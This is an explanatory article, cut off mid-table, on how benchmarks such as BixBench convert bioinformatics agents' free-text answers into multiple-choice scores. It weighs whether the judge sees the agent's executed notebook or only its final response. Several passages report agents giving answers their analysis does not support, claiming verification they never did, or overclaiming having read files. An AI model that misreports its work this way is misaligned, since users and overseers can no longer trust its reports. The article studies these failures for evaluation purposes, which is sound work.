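# Multiple-choice scoring of AI agents' open answers: showing the judge the executed analysis or only the final response

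## How an agent's written answer becomes a multiple-choice score

Some tests of AI agents, systems that act on a computer as well as produce text, give the agent a folder of data and a scientific question. The agent writes and runs its own analysis, then answers in its own words. Because free text is hard to grade automatically, some test designers write a short list of fixed options for each question, and a second AI model picks the option that matches the agent's answer. The multiple-choice score is the share of questions on which this second model picks the correct option. In bio-xyz's *bio-benchmark*, a public program for running such tests, the second model is called the "option selector".

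The option selector always receives the agent's final response, the text the agent submits as its answer. Designers must decide whether it also receives the executed trace, a record of the code the agent ran and the resulting output. Selection is called response-only without the trace and trace-conditioned with it. This choice can change whether the same work earns a point.

The main example is BixBench, a benchmark (a set of test questions with a fixed scoring method) for bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data. Its makers at the non-profit FutureHouse gave the option selector the trace. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) left out the trace when they tested an agent built at their company, Bio.xyz. Their paper, *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, compares the two procedures.

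### Agents, notebooks and judges

A data-analysis agent is a language model in a loop with a computer. The model writes code, the computer runs it, and the model uses the output to choose what to do next. The agent that Weidener and colleagues describe splits this loop into several states. A planning state breaks the task into steps and chooses the next one. A code-generation state writes code for that step, and an execution state runs it. If the code crashes, the error message goes back for another attempt, up to a set number of tries. An observation state then picks out whatever in the output might matter, and a reflection state adds those findings to a running list of facts, warnings and rules about the data. The loop repeats until the planning state determines that the request is satisfied or that no reasonable approaches remain. An answering state writes the reply only after the loop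 ends.

That last step matters for scoring because, in the answering state, a language model writes a new summary of finished work and can get it wrong. An agent can compute the right number and report a different one, or report a number it never computed.

In this field the trace is usually a notebook, a document in which cells of code alternate with the output each cell produced, such as a number, table, plot or error message. BixBench involves both a human expert's notebook, which contains the analysis behind the questions and their reference answers, and the agent's notebook, which contains the agent's attempt. In trace-conditioned selection, the selector receives the agent's notebook, not the expert's.

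A judge model is a language model that grades another model's answers. In *GroupMemBench* (2026), for example, a benchmark of how well agents remember group conversations, the judge is OpenAI's GPT-5. It receives the question, a reference answer and the agent's answer, along with instructions to be strict but accept a paraphrase with the same meaning. It writes a short paragraph of reasoning and ends with a one-line verdict, correct or incorrect. It judges each answer once, with no vote over repeated judgments.

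In the theory of testing, a construct is the ability or property that a score is supposed to measure. An arithmetic exam in a foreign language is intended to measure arithmetic, but the marks also depend on reading. A data-analysis benchmark has at least two possible constructs: the ability to carry out a correct analysis, and the ability to give a correct answer to the person who asked. An agent that does one usually does the other. The choice between the two protocols matters in the runs where the agent does only one.

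### What BixBench contains and how it scores an agent

FutureHouse released BixBench on 4 March 2025, in partnership with ScienceMachine. *Announcing BixBench* (Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built it. They gathered real analyses from bioinformatics experts, whom they recruited in part by writing to researchers who had published relevant papers. Each analysis became a capsule containing a hypothesis or research question, the input data, the expert's analysis code, a short statement of the result and a true-or-false verdict on the hypothesis. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, drafted several questions from each analysis. Analysts approved, edited or rejected the drafts, and another pass with a language model removed duplicates. Each capsule ended up with three to eight questions.

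Every reference answer therefore comes from one completed analysis, and a different expert might have made different choices. In an example from Weidener and colleagues, a question asks what percentage of microRNAs (short RNA molecules, here from blood serum) differ between patients and controls before any correction for multiple testing. It doesn't specify which molecules count as detected or which version of the t-test to use, and both choices can change the percentage. Their agent kept getting this question wrong over repeated runs but reliably solved better-specified questions on the same data.

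In a test run, the agent receives the data and the questions, works through its loop and submits a final response. bio-xyz puts all the questions about a capsule in a single request, so the response can be just a numbered list of values. This response can yield three scores.

For the open-response score, a judge model compares the response with the expert's reference answer and marks it correct or incorrect. For multiple choice with refusal, the option selector chooses from a list that contains the correct option, some distractors (wrong options) and a refusal option, "Insufficient information to answer the question". For multiple choice without refusal, the list has no refusal option, so the selector must choose one of the other answers. Rodriques and colleagues had multiple-choice options drafted for every question but intended the benchmark mainly for open answers.

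The chance of guessing correctly differs between the two multiple-choice scores. BixBench questions normally offer four substantive options, so blind guessing gets 25% right. *CoRefine* (2026), a paper on how models can refine their own answers, calculates that adding the refusal option lowers this to 20%. Over 205 questions, someone guessing among five options would score between roughly 15% and 25%. Because a refusal counts as a miss, a selector that always refused would score zero, and a result well below 20% suggests frequent refusal more than bad guessing. Weidener and colleagues point out that declining to draw a conclusion from weak data is often right in real research, so the score with refusal may partly measure an aversion to risk.

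### Versions and scores since 2025

BixBench launched with 296 questions on 53 analytical scenarios, and the models of early 2025 did badly on it. In open response, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 17% right and OpenAI's GPT-4o got 9%. In multiple choice with a refusal option, both models scored below chance, which Rodriques and colleagues attributed to how readily the models refused. Without that option, both scored slightly above chance, close to a baseline that involved no data analysis. Taking majority votes over ten parallel runs per capsule did not help. With the refusal option, accuracy dropped somewhat as the number of votes grew, probably because refusals accumulated.

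The set later shrank to 205 questions, according to FutureHouse's dataset page, last updated on 1 October 2025. Weidener and colleagues used this version, numbered 1.5. One of the removed questions was about the effect of including two particular samples in the microRNA data. Weidener and colleagues count 54 capsules in the smaller set, while *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 61 in its text and 54 in its results table.

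In February 2026 Phylo, the company behind the agent Biomni Lab, examined why even the best agents still missed about half of the questions. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) attributes some failures to the agents' weak grasp of biology, such as mixing up genes with raised activity and genes with lowered activity. Other failures came from ambiguous questions, including one that did not specify whether "benign" variants include "likely benign" ones. Some reference answers were also wrong, for instance because the expert had run a statistical tool on already normalised data.

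Phylo then made a smaller set, *BixBench-Verified-50*, with 50 questions from 33 capsules. Domain experts helped with the review, and 17 of the 50 questions have new wording or a corrected answer. Biomni Lab scored 52.2% on the full benchmark and 88.7% on the subset. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, went from 39.5% to 65.3%. Phylo interprets these increases as confirmation that many earlier failures were due to faults in the benchmark. That is plausible, but part of the rise may come from which questions were kept, because the comparison is with the full benchmark rather than the original versions of the same 50 questions.

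*BixBench-Verified-50* also assigns each question one of three kinds of verifier for open answers. For 17 of the 50 questions, a string verifier checks the text of the answer against the reference. For 13, a range verifier checks whether a number falls inside an accepted interval. Only the remaining 20 use a model verifier, or judge. The dataset keeps the distractors, so anyone can still compute multiple-choice scores, and it includes the experts' executed notebooks.

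Frontier models have since largely saturated BixBench. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports a higher score for that model than any other published BixBench score, and *LifeSciBench*, another OpenAI publication, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, describes the benchmark as "mostly saturated by current frontier models". In September 2026 Shao and colleagues reported that their multi-agent system, Bioinfoysis, scored 82.4%, or 169 of the 205 questions. That figure is hard to interpret, partly because they audited the benchmark question by question and used what they learned to write the procedures that their agents follow, in a few cases keeping notes on conventions peculiar to old BixBench tasks. The audit also found many questions with more than one defensible answer, so it is unclear how far above 82% a sound analyst could expect to score.

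Recent work has moved on to larger tasks. In *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026), agents redo the analyses of whole published studies from raw data. A program compares the resulting data files with those of the original study, so there is no written answer to convert. The best model, GPT 5.6 Sol, scores 0.48. The older benchmark remains useful for studying conversion because both protocols exist for it.

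### The two protocols as functions

The difference between the protocols is easiest to see if each grading model is written as a function of what it receives:

- Response-only selection: S(question, response, options) → one option
- Trace-conditioned selection: S(question, response, trace, options) → one option
- Open-response grading: J(question, response, reference answer) → correct or incorrect

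For both kinds of selection, the chosen option then earns a point if it matches the answer key and no point otherwise. Weidener and colleagues list the response, the options and, for the original protocol, the executed notebook as inputs, but do not mention the question separately. Both functions include the question because the options mean little without it. Since it is the same in both, it does not affect the comparison between them.

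The judge J has the reference answer, while the selector S has a list containing the correct value, unlabeled, among distractors. The judge doesn't have the distractors, and having them makes the selector's task easier in one respect. Suppose the reference is 42.5%, the agent writes "about 40%", and no distractor is closer to 40%. The judge has to decide whether 40% is close enough to 42.5% to count as correct, but the selector only has to pick the closest option.

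The selector is also a language model, so when the response contains little useful information, it can choose an option based on biology learned in training or on which option looks most like an answer. Neither protocol prevents this.

Under response-only selection, the trace can affect the score only through the response. Two agents that submit the same response therefore get the same score, apart from any randomness in the selector, even if one did the analysis and the other guessed. Trace-conditioned selection can give them different scores. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that their response-only score reflects "response-option consistency" more than whether the executed analysis supports the choice, a limitation they accept to make results easier to reproduce.

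### One question, four runs

Weidener and colleagues illustrate open response with this question: what percentage of the genes differentially expressed in strain 97 (more or less active than in a comparison strain) are also differentially expressed in strain 99? Suppose their sample answer, 42.5%, is correct. The counts and options that follow are invented.

Suppose 400 genes are differentially expressed in strain 97, 630 in strain 99, and 170 in both. The correct answer is 170 divided by 400, or 42.5%. The other options, 19.8%, 27.0% and 57.5%, each result from a plausible mistake. Dividing 170 by the 630 genes for strain 99 gives 27.0%, and dividing it by the 860 genes differentially expressed in at least one strain gives 19.8%. The last option, 57.5%, is the share of the 400 genes for strain 97 that are not differentially expressed in strain 99.

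The table shows what a competent selector would do with four runs. The outcomes follow from what each grader receives and are not experimental results.

| Run | Trace | Final response | Open response | Response-only selection | Trace-conditioned selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Prints 170/400 = 0.425 | "42.5%" | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Trace right, response wrong | Prints 170/400 = 0.425 | "27.0%" | Wrong | Wrong | Correct if the selector follows the trace, wrong if it follows the response |
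| Response right but unsupported | Strain 99 file fails to load | "42.5%" | Correct | Correct | With refusal: wrong if the selector refuses for lack of evidence. Without: probably correct |
| Response too vague | Prints 170/400 = 0.425 | "A sizeable minority of the genes" | Wrong | With refusal: probably a refusal, so wrong. Without: a guess | Correct |

When the trace is right but the response is wrong, the response matches one of the distractors word for word, so the response-only selector picks that distractor and the agent gets no point. The trace-conditioned selector sees both 0.425 in the notebook and 27.0% in the response, and has to choose between them. The published descriptions of the original protocol list the selector's inputs but give no rule for such a conflict. If the score is meant to measure correct analysis, 42.5% is the better choice, since the agent did find it. If it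 is meant to measure whether the person who asked got a correct answer, the agent failed, because that person would have read 27.0%.

If the agent in this run misreported its figure as 45%, which is not on the list, a judge would probably mark it wrong. But a response-only selector with no refusal option would probably choose 42.5%, the nearest value, and the agent would get the point. With response-only selection, the distractors' values therefore determine how large a reporting error can still earn the point.

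An unsupported correct response could be a lucky guess, or the model might have recalled the figure from a published paper. The judge and the response-only selector both give it full credit because nothing they receive distinguishes this run from one in which the agent computed the answer from the data. A selector with the trace can find out that the agent never read the data for strain 99, but it may still match "42.5%" to "42.5%" and ignore the notebook. Even if it detects the problem, it cannot report it without a refusal option. It has to choose one of the four values, and the response is its only evidence for any of them.

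With the vague response, the advantage shifts to showing the notebook. "A sizeable minority" rules out 57.5% but fits the other three options about equally well, so a selector that sees only the response and must choose will be right about one time in three. With the notebook, the selector can read off 0.425 and choose correctly, but it then completes a step that the agent left undone. If the notebook showed the counts 170 and 400 but not their ratio, the selector could even do the division itself, and the agent's score would then include some of the selector's arithmetic.

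BixBench also contains a related but stricter question, which counts only genes that strains 97 and 99 share with each other and with no other strain. The reference answer is 10.6%, and the options are 31.8%, 0.9%, 10.6% and 29.8%. The agent that Weidener and colleagues tested answered 48.9%, which the open-response judge marked wrong. The response-only selector refused when it had that option. Without it, the selector chose 29.8%, although 31.8% is closer to the agent's answer, so a forced choice is not always the nearest number. On the next question from the same capsule, the agent answered 161 genes and the reference answer was 166. The selector again refused when it could, but it chose 166 when it had to pick an answer, so the agent's wrong open answer was scored as correct in multiple choice. Weidener and colleagues report no parallel run in which the selector had the notebook, so we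 don't know how the notebook would have affected either result.

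## The case for showing only the final response

Weidener and colleagues give two main reasons for withholding the notebook from the option selector. Withholding it separates the choice of an option from "notebook-state variability" and makes the evaluation easier to reproduce. They add that outside groups already evaluate agents in this simpler way, but they do not name the groups.

They do not define notebook-state variability either, but the general problem is familiar. A notebook keeps its variables in memory between cells, so a cell's output depends on which cells ran before it. The notebook also keeps an agent's failed attempts, such as crashes and wrong filters, so two runs on the same data may leave quite different records. If both runs end with the response "42.5%", a response-only selector gets the same input both times, but a trace-conditioned selector gets two different documents,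 one of which may contain an abandoned 27.0%, and may choose differently.

Repeating a response-only score requires little material. The paper's appendix lists the reference answer, the options and the agent's answer for each question, along with the selector's choices with and without a refusal option. Anyone with that table and a language model can repeat the selection. To repeat trace-conditioned selection, they would also need dozens of notebooks and would have to decide whether to feed in long ones whole and whether to include the plots. Including plots could confuse the selector. When Rodriques and colleagues built the original benchmark, plots seemed to confuse the models, and their agent did somewhat better when they told it not to produce any.

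Besides conceding that their score mainly reflects consistency between response and option, Weidener and colleagues call multiple-choice results "an auxiliary diagnostic" and not a strict replication of the original protocol. They consider open response the closest to real scientific work, because a working scientist has no list of candidate answers. They also warn that removing the refusal option may encourage guessing. Their abstract has fewer caveats, with the 64.4% from forced multiple choice placed beside the 48.8% from open response and no mention of the change of protocol.

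They cite a capsule on RNA methylation, a chemical marking of RNA, as evidence that the scores reflect real analysis. Their agent reproduced all six reference values, compared with four for K-Dense Analyst, a competing agent, and none for GPT-5. Six specific statistics are hard to guess, so the agent very probably did that analysis. But this is only one capsule, and the agent's open answers there were already right, so it is weak evidence about questions where the open answer was wrong and the selector still awarded a point.

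### Users, unfinished work and closed systems

Apart from reproducibility, one argument for showing the judge only the final response is that users act on that response. A biologist who reads 27.0% will plan the next experiment around that figure, so a benchmark that gives credit for 42.5% in the notebook overstates how useful the agent is.

Showing the judge only the final response fits a common understanding of what BixBench is for. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* describes BixBench as grading whether a model's conclusions match those of scientists, whereas BLADE checks whether the model takes similar analysis steps to a human scientist. Koch and colleagues also score what the agent hands over, in their case 138 output files from 20 studies.

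How widely the argument applies depends on what users receive. Edison Scientific's commercial agent, Edison Analysis, gives users a written report and a notebook that they can download, check and extend. A careful user of that system could catch the wrong percentage, unlike someone who gets only a line of text.

A selector that sees the notebook might also finish work that the agent left undone. Answer Regeneration, a method studied in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025), carries a similar risk. In this method, a model receives a question and the full reasoning from another model call, then writes the final answer afresh. When R1-Llama-8B, a small model, wrote the final answers from its own reasoning, it scored 68.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When other models wrote the final answers from the same reasoning, the scores ranged from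 67.5% to 72.5%. The highest score came with Qwen3-8B, which does much better on MMLU than R1-Llama-8B does.

R1-Llama-8B deserves the extra points if Qwen3-8B was better at finding the answer R1-Llama-8B had already reached, but not if Qwen3-8B used its own knowledge. We can't tell from the score which happened. Jo and colleagues consider the results with different models generally similar, but they still recommend that the model under test write the final answer, since they regard that step as part of what the test evaluates. BixBench gives the step to a separate model under both protocols, but withholding the notebook at least leaves that model less unfinished work to complete.

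Showing only the final response does not stop the selector from supplying an answer that the response didn't give. One BixBench question groups healthcare workers by number of patients seen and asks in which group COVID-19 severity differed significantly between those who received the BCG vaccine and those on placebo. The agent that Weidener and colleagues tested replied that no group showed a significant difference. The selector declined to choose when it had a refusal option, but without one it chose "1-50", the correct option, and the agent got a point for a finding that its response had denied. A response-only score therefore reflects the response much more reliably when the selector may refuse.

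Requiring traces could also exclude some closed systems from the comparison, because their developers may not want to release traces that can reveal how a product works. Weidener and colleagues have themselves published the program that coordinates their agents but not the data-analysis component that they tested. Developers can still release a closed system's traces, as with Edison Analysis. The risk of exclusion is therefore a reason to make response-only scoring a minimum that every developer can meet, but not a reason to ignore a trace that is available.

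### How much reproducibility it gains

Weidener and colleagues present better reproducibility as a result of their design, but they report no experiment that repeats both protocols and compares the spread. To judge the claim, it helps to separate three reasons why a score might change:

- **Questions:** the benchmark could have contained different questions of the same kind.
- **Agent runs:** the agent could have carried out a different analysis or written a different response.
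- **Selector calls:** the selector could have picked a different option from the same input.

Withholding the notebook has no effect on the first. It removes the part of the second that appears only in the notebook, and it may reduce the third if the judge reads short inputs more consistently.

A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. The standard error of a score is its typical distance from the score the agent would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For 64.4% correct on 205 questions, treated as independent, it is

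√(0.644 × 0.356 / 205) ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points.

Now suppose, purely for illustration, that the selector is tossing a coin on a tenth of the questions, or about 20 of them. If someone repeated the selection on the same responses, the score would vary with a standard deviation of

√(0.1 × 0.25 / 205) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points.

The 3.3 points already reflect every reason why an answer might be marked right or wrong in a single run, so adding the 1.1 points would count the selector's variation twice. A perfectly consistent selector would remove the 1.1-point variation from re-scoring the same answers, but if the average score stayed the same, the uncertainty about how the agent would do on new questions would still be 3.3 points.

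The standard error of 3.3 points is probably too low, because the agent tends to get questions about the same capsule right or wrong together. In open response, it got all five questions right in one capsule on brain-cell counts and all five wrong in the capsule on bacterial strains. With about four questions per capsule and a correlation of 0.3 between them (another invented figure), the standard error would be about 4.5 points. The choice of questions would then matter even more relative to the selector.

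The appendix contains some questions on which the selector's choice may be close to a coin flip, though the total number is unknown. For one question about the correlation between gene length and gene activity, the agent answered 0.0551. The correct option was the range 0.03 to 0.05, and a distractor was 0.06 to 0.08. The answer is almost exactly halfway between them. The selector picked the distractor, but on another call it might have picked the correct range. In a capsule on gene activity, the agent twice replied that the answer could not be determined from the data, and without a refusal option the selector still had to pick a number each time.

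When the selector was allowed to refuse, it did so on 20 of the 60 questions in the first sixteen capsules listed in the appendix. If forced to choose, it may still pick the same option every time on some of those 20, since a model can make an arbitrary choice consistently. Repeating the selector calls would show how many of the choices are unstable, without running the agent again.

Weidener and colleagues mention repeated runs for only two capsules, and they repeated the agent's work, not the judge's scoring. One was the microRNA capsule, where answers to the vaguer questions were repeatedly marked wrong. In the other, a question asks for an average over "all 5 trees" (evolutionary trees), although the data folder contains more than five and nothing says which to use. The agent still gave the expected answer consistently. A vague question can therefore produce consistent scores, whether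 the answers are marked right or wrong.

bio-xyz later ran its agent eleven times on the 50 questions of BixBench-Verified-50. Without a refusal option, the average was 90.0% and the best repeat reached 96.0%, a difference of three questions. Each repeat involved a new agent run as well as new selector calls, so the spread does not show how much the selector contributed. bio-xyz also reports a 95% confidence interval of 87.2% to 92.2%, calculated as though the 550 answers were independent. They are eleven answers to each of 50 questions, so the interval is too narrow as a guide to performance on other questions.

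Whether response-only scoring improves reproducibility therefore depends on what someone wants to repeat. If a second laboratory checks the scoring using the first one's saved files, the selector gets exactly the same input as before under either protocol, because the saved notebooks have not changed. The response-only input is shorter and easier to handle, but there is no variation between notebooks for it to remove.

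If the second laboratory reruns the agent, both the response and the notebook may change. Response-only scoring ignores changes in the notebook that do not affect the response, and here Weidener and colleagues' claim is most convincing. But some of the ignored changes are important, such as when one run calculates the answer and the next guesses it.

Showing the selector the notebook can also make scores steadier. Suppose an agent calculates 42.5% in two runs but reports "42.5%" in one and "a sizeable minority" in the other. A selector with the notebook could award the point both times, while a response-only selector might award it only once. Which protocol gives steadier scores depends on whether an agent's notebooks or its final responses vary more in ways that affect the selector, and Weidener and colleagues did not measure either.

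### What changes when the reading rule changes

Researchers have studied a related problem in ordinary multiple-choice tests, where a model sees the options but writes free text before or instead of naming one. A program or model must then decide which option the text contains. These studies show how much a score can depend on the program or model that reads the text, but they are only an approximate guide to BixBench, where the agent never sees the options.

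*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models under four prompt settings and compared automatic readings of their answers with human labels for 1,000 outputs. Conventional pattern-matching often missed correct answers and so underestimated the models. Language models used to read the answers also made systematic errors, and sometimes answered the question themselves instead of reporting the answer they were given, a mistake that a response-only selector can also make.

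Molfese and colleagues also found that strict formatting instructions make the tested model's answer easier to extract, but that letting the model write freely helps it reason. BixBench's two-stage design avoids some of this trade-off by letting the agent work without regard to the options, though this leaves more to interpret in the second stage.

Jo and colleagues provide more evidence of how much scores can change with the rule used to extract the answer. They applied five extraction rules to five open models that reason in writing before answering. The strictest rule looked for a set phrase such as "Answer: X", while another took the last standalone capital letter. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more options, Qwen3-32B scored 15.3% under the strictest rule and 68.4% under the best of the five. A rule built into the testing software gave 72.1%, and Answer Regeneration gave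 77.0%.

The scoring method also changed the ranking of models. On MMLU, the strictest rule put Qwen3-8B ahead of the larger Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B. A more flexible version of that rule put the 14B model first and the 8B model last of the three. Answer Regeneration ranked them by size, and it scored each of the five models tested 1.2 to 5.0 points higher than the best rule for that model. Jo and colleagues take the more intuitive ranking as a sign that their method is more accurate. This is weak evidence by itself, since a larger model need not score higher on every test.

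A human check gives better support. Jo and colleagues hand-labelled the answer that the reasoning had reached in 300 outputs where regeneration and the extraction rule disagreed. Regeneration matched these labels far more often than the extraction rule did.

This favours using a language model rather than a rigid pattern to read answers. It also gives some support for showing the judge the notebook, because the regenerating model received the whole reasoning and found answers that the rules missed. But Jo and colleagues did not give the same reader a short final response and the full reasoning and compare the results, which is the comparison that matters for BixBench. The reasoning text was also the model's own argument, with no code or computed results.

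Whether more text helps depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. In one study, between 2.8% and 6.8% of outputs reached the length limit before the model had finished reasoning. Regeneration could still produce an answer for them, and accuracy on these outputs improved. That may be useful to someone who wants to know what the model had worked out, but someone testing whether it delivers an answer would count the same outputs as failures.

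Which model serves as judge or selector can matter even more than the text it receives. Jo and colleagues had several models judge the same Qwen3-32B answers to TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions. Qwen3-32B itself passed 3.1% of the answers, while R1-Llama-8B passed 93.9%. Human checks showed that Qwen3-32B rejected correct answers and R1-Llama-8B tended to accept everything. These were fairly small open models, and a current frontier model would probably judge much better. Still, a description of a protocol is incomplete without the name of the judge or selector. Weidener and colleagues describe what their selector received but do not name the model or give its settings. This omission weakens their claim to reproducibility more than leaving out the notebook strengthens it.

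A short response could make a second model unnecessary. In *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*, Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026) compared small trained language models with a simple program that counts the words a response shares with each option. They used three question sets, with responses from five to eight models on each. People had labelled each response with the matching option or with "none". The table shows how often each method agreed with those labels.

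| Question set | Word-matching program | Best overall trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Personality questionnaire | 96% | 90% |
| School science (ARC) | 90% | 83% |
| MMLU-Pro | 74% | 65% |

The simple program did best on all three sets, and it always gives the same output for the same input. It would need changes for BixBench, where an agent may write 0.050128 when the correct option is 0.05. A program that compares numbers could handle that case and many like it, but it could not easily handle a notebook containing hundreds of numbers, most of them intermediate results. If reproducibility is the main goal, a fixed program that reads only the final response is a better choice than either of the BixBench protocols, at least for numerical questions.

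Stroligo and colleagues also found that all their methods generally did worse on wordier responses. This is thin evidence against giving a selector a whole notebook, because the classifiers were tiny by current standards, and the set with the longest responses also had the hardest options and the most responses that fitted none of them (22%). People found this set difficult too, and the researchers discarded 126 of about 600 responses because the two annotators disagreed. Some cases depended on a convention, such as whether "(3)" should count as a match for "3. sometimes". A selector for BixBench answers needs similar conventions for rounding and near misses, whether or not it has the notebook.

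### Comparing scores across protocols

A new protocol does no harm to a comparison if every system goes through it. Weidener and colleagues instead put their response-only scores in the same charts as scores that other groups had published. For multiple choice without refusal, the comparison looks like this:

| System | Score | Questions in the benchmark | Input to the selector |
|---|---|---|---|
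| Agent of Weidener and colleagues | 64.4% | 205 | Response only |
| Edison Analysis | 46% | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40% | 296 | Response and notebook |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 296 | Response and notebook |

The Claude and GPT-4o scores come from the original benchmark, before its maintainers removed about 90 questions. Both models also date from 2024, which makes them too old for a fair comparison with the agent in the January 2026 paper. Some of the gap surely reflects a better agent, since Weidener and colleagues also report large leads in open response, which doesn't involve the notebook. But we can't tell from the charts how much of the multiple-choice gap comes from the agent, the questions or the protocol. We can't even assume that response-only selection raises scores, because seeing the notebook can help the judge interpret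 a vague response as well as reveal that a response is unsupported.

The chart also shows the older baselines scoring above the 20% chance level with a refusal option (21% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude), although Rodriques and colleagues had reported below-chance results for both. They may have defined chance differently or used other runs.

The Edison figure is the most uncertain. In its 2025 announcement, Edison Scientific reported 46% "overall accuracy" on BixBench without saying whether this meant open response or multiple choice. Weidener and colleagues chart it as multiple choice without refusal, which gives their agent a lead of 18.4 points. If it was an open-response score, it should be compared with their agent's open-response score of 48.8%, which reduces the lead to 2.8 points, less than one standard error.

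The problem has carried over to BixBench-Verified-50. K-Dense announced 90.0% for its agent K-Dense Web, or 45 of 50 questions. Phylo reported 88.7% for Biomni Lab, which may be an open-response score because Phylo's dataset comes with verifiers for open answers. Mirror Physics' *Benchmarking Scientific Intelligence* reports 92.0% for the agent Axon in multiple choice without refusal, after a majority vote over five runs, and 89.2% without the vote. Each question is worth two points, so these scores all differ by less than two questions. The answer format can make a much larger difference. In repeated runs by bio-xyz, the same agent scored 71.3% in open response and 90.0% in multiple choice without refusal. Two agents with the same reported score could therefore perform very differently in the same format if one developer reported open response and the other multiple choice.

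Mirror Physics makes this complaint, saying that it is very unclear which metric BixBench users have been reporting. It attributes the problem to a lack of portable, bug-free code, which leaves each group to interpret the protocol and write its own version. Its own report is more careful than most and specifies the answer format, the number of runs and the voting rule, but not whether the selector received Axon's notebook.

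## The case for showing the executed analysis

BixBench tests data analysis, so an agent should get a point only if it analysed the data and its analysis supports its answer. The notebook can often show whether it did, while a final response of "42.5%" would read the same if the agent had guessed.

The benchmark's aims favour this view. According to Weidener and colleagues, BixBench's questions were meant to be impossible to answer from memory and to require a valid analysis. If every question met these aims, a correct open answer would be good evidence of a correct analysis, and the notebook would add little.

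Multiple choice weakens that evidence. One question in the appendix of Weidener and colleagues asks for an odds ratio, a measure of how strongly two things are associated, and the correct option is the range 0.74 to 0.77. The agent answered 0.8359, which the judge marked wrong. When the selector saw only the response and had no refusal option, it chose 0.74 to 0.77, and the agent got the point. Unless the notebook contained a better figure that the agent failed to report, nothing in the analysis supported the credited answer.

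*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a paper on judges that gather their own evidence, describes how a judge has to fall back on what it already believes when the text it is given lacks the decisive evidence, and may reject a valid approach that it doesn't know. A notebook supplies missing evidence, but not always all of it, because an agent can write results to files that it never prints.

### Silent failures in biology

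Phylo argued in February 2026 that failures in biological analysis are silent. In its example, an agent returns a clean chart, a ranked list of genes and a confident interpretation. But the trace shows that the agent used the wrong normalisation, ignored batch effects (differences caused by how or when a laboratory processed the samples) and cited a paper that doesn't exist. Phylo says that bad code crashes and a mathematician can check a proof, but a flawed biological analysis can guide experiments and drug development for months before anyone notices.

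Phylo also appeals to how scientists judge each other's work. Peer reviewers can rarely repeat an experiment, so they examine the methods, controls and analytical choices as well as the conclusions. A lab head asks a trainee why they chose a particular normalisation and what happens if they remove an outlier. Similarly, someone reading an agent's notebook could notice that it ran five statistical tests and reported only the one that gave a significant result.

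The analogy to peer review is imperfect because reviewers examine methods partly as a substitute for knowing the right answer, whereas BixBench has a reference answer for every question. But the people who will use the agent have neither a reference answer nor four options to choose from. An answer that is only close to the right option can earn a point on the benchmark, but it would be wrong in a laboratory. If the score is meant to predict how the agent will do on new data, giving points for answers the analysis doesn't support makes that prediction too optimistic.

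Phylo's argument supports examining traces in general more than it supports BixBench's original protocol. Phylo objects that an agent that handles the data well but chooses a different, reasonable statistical method gets the same zero as an agent that fails at every step. Showing the notebook to an option selector doesn't change that, because the selector still picks one option, which is scored right or wrong. Phylo lists BixBench among the benchmarks that evaluate only final answers. It also accepts right-or-wrong scoring for short factual questions, and many BixBench answers are single numbers. Phylo has a commercial interest in trace scoring, since it sells an agent and introduced BiomniBench, its own benchmark for scoring traces, in the same article.

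### Right answers without support

Research on other kinds of agents shows that correct answers can lack support. *SearchAtlas* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, audited 100 runs chosen because the quality of the search didn't match the correctness of the answer. In some runs, the agent answered correctly from prior knowledge instead of from anything it retrieved. Because the runs were chosen for this mismatch, we can't use the audit to estimate how common such shortcuts are.

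An agent can also give a correct answer and misdescribe the evidence for it. In one case from *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), an agent found the right essay title but claimed, without support in the trace, that it had independently verified seven talks and every condition in the question. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents falsely claimed to have read files in full. The judge was given a record of which files' contents had reached the agent, because the agent's report alone could not show whether such a claim was true.

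None of this shows how much of a benchmark score comes from unsupported answers. To measure that, someone has to trace each answer back through the agent's work.

### Computed, seen and answered

In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents with PHREEQC, a chemistry simulator that calculates, for example, the acidity of water after a reaction. It always produces the same output from the same input. An agent reads a multiple-choice question, writes an input file, runs the simulator, reads the results and picks one of four options. The researchers re-ran all 200 original questions and kept the 158 whose correct option matched the simulator's output exactly. Without the simulator, no model scored above 46.2%.

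The experiment varied how the agent received the simulator's report. In one condition, the software pasted the report into the conversation, cutting the middle out of very long ones. In another, the agent received a table of contents and had to open the sections it wanted. The agents could also ask the simulator to write chosen results to a separate file, which gave the same values to more digits.

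Zhang and colleagues then re-ran every simulation that the agents had run, 11,007 in all, and searched everything that the agents had received. For the 137 questions with numerical answers, they asked three things about the keyed value, meaning the value in the correct option:

- **Computed (p):** did any of the agent's own simulations print the keyed value?
- **Seen (s):** if so, did that value reach the agent?
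- **Answered (c):** if the agent saw it, did the agent choose the correct option?

Multiplying the three rates gives the share of questions that the agent answered correctly with the keyed value in view. Some correct answers remain, which the researchers call unsupported. These are guesses and cases where the agent picked the option nearest to a wrong result. The full formula is

accuracy = p × s × c + unsupported correct answers.

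For GPT-5.2 with the report pasted in, the supported part is

0.650 × 0.966 × 0.953 ≈ 0.598, or 59.8% of the numerical questions.

The table gives the same calculation for the other main conditions. The last column is the product of the published rates.

| Model | How it got the report | Computed | Seen, if computed | Answered, if seen | Supported and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Pasted in | 52.6% | 98.6% | 94.4% | 49.0% |
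| GPT-5.1 | Table of contents | 54.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% | 39.7% |
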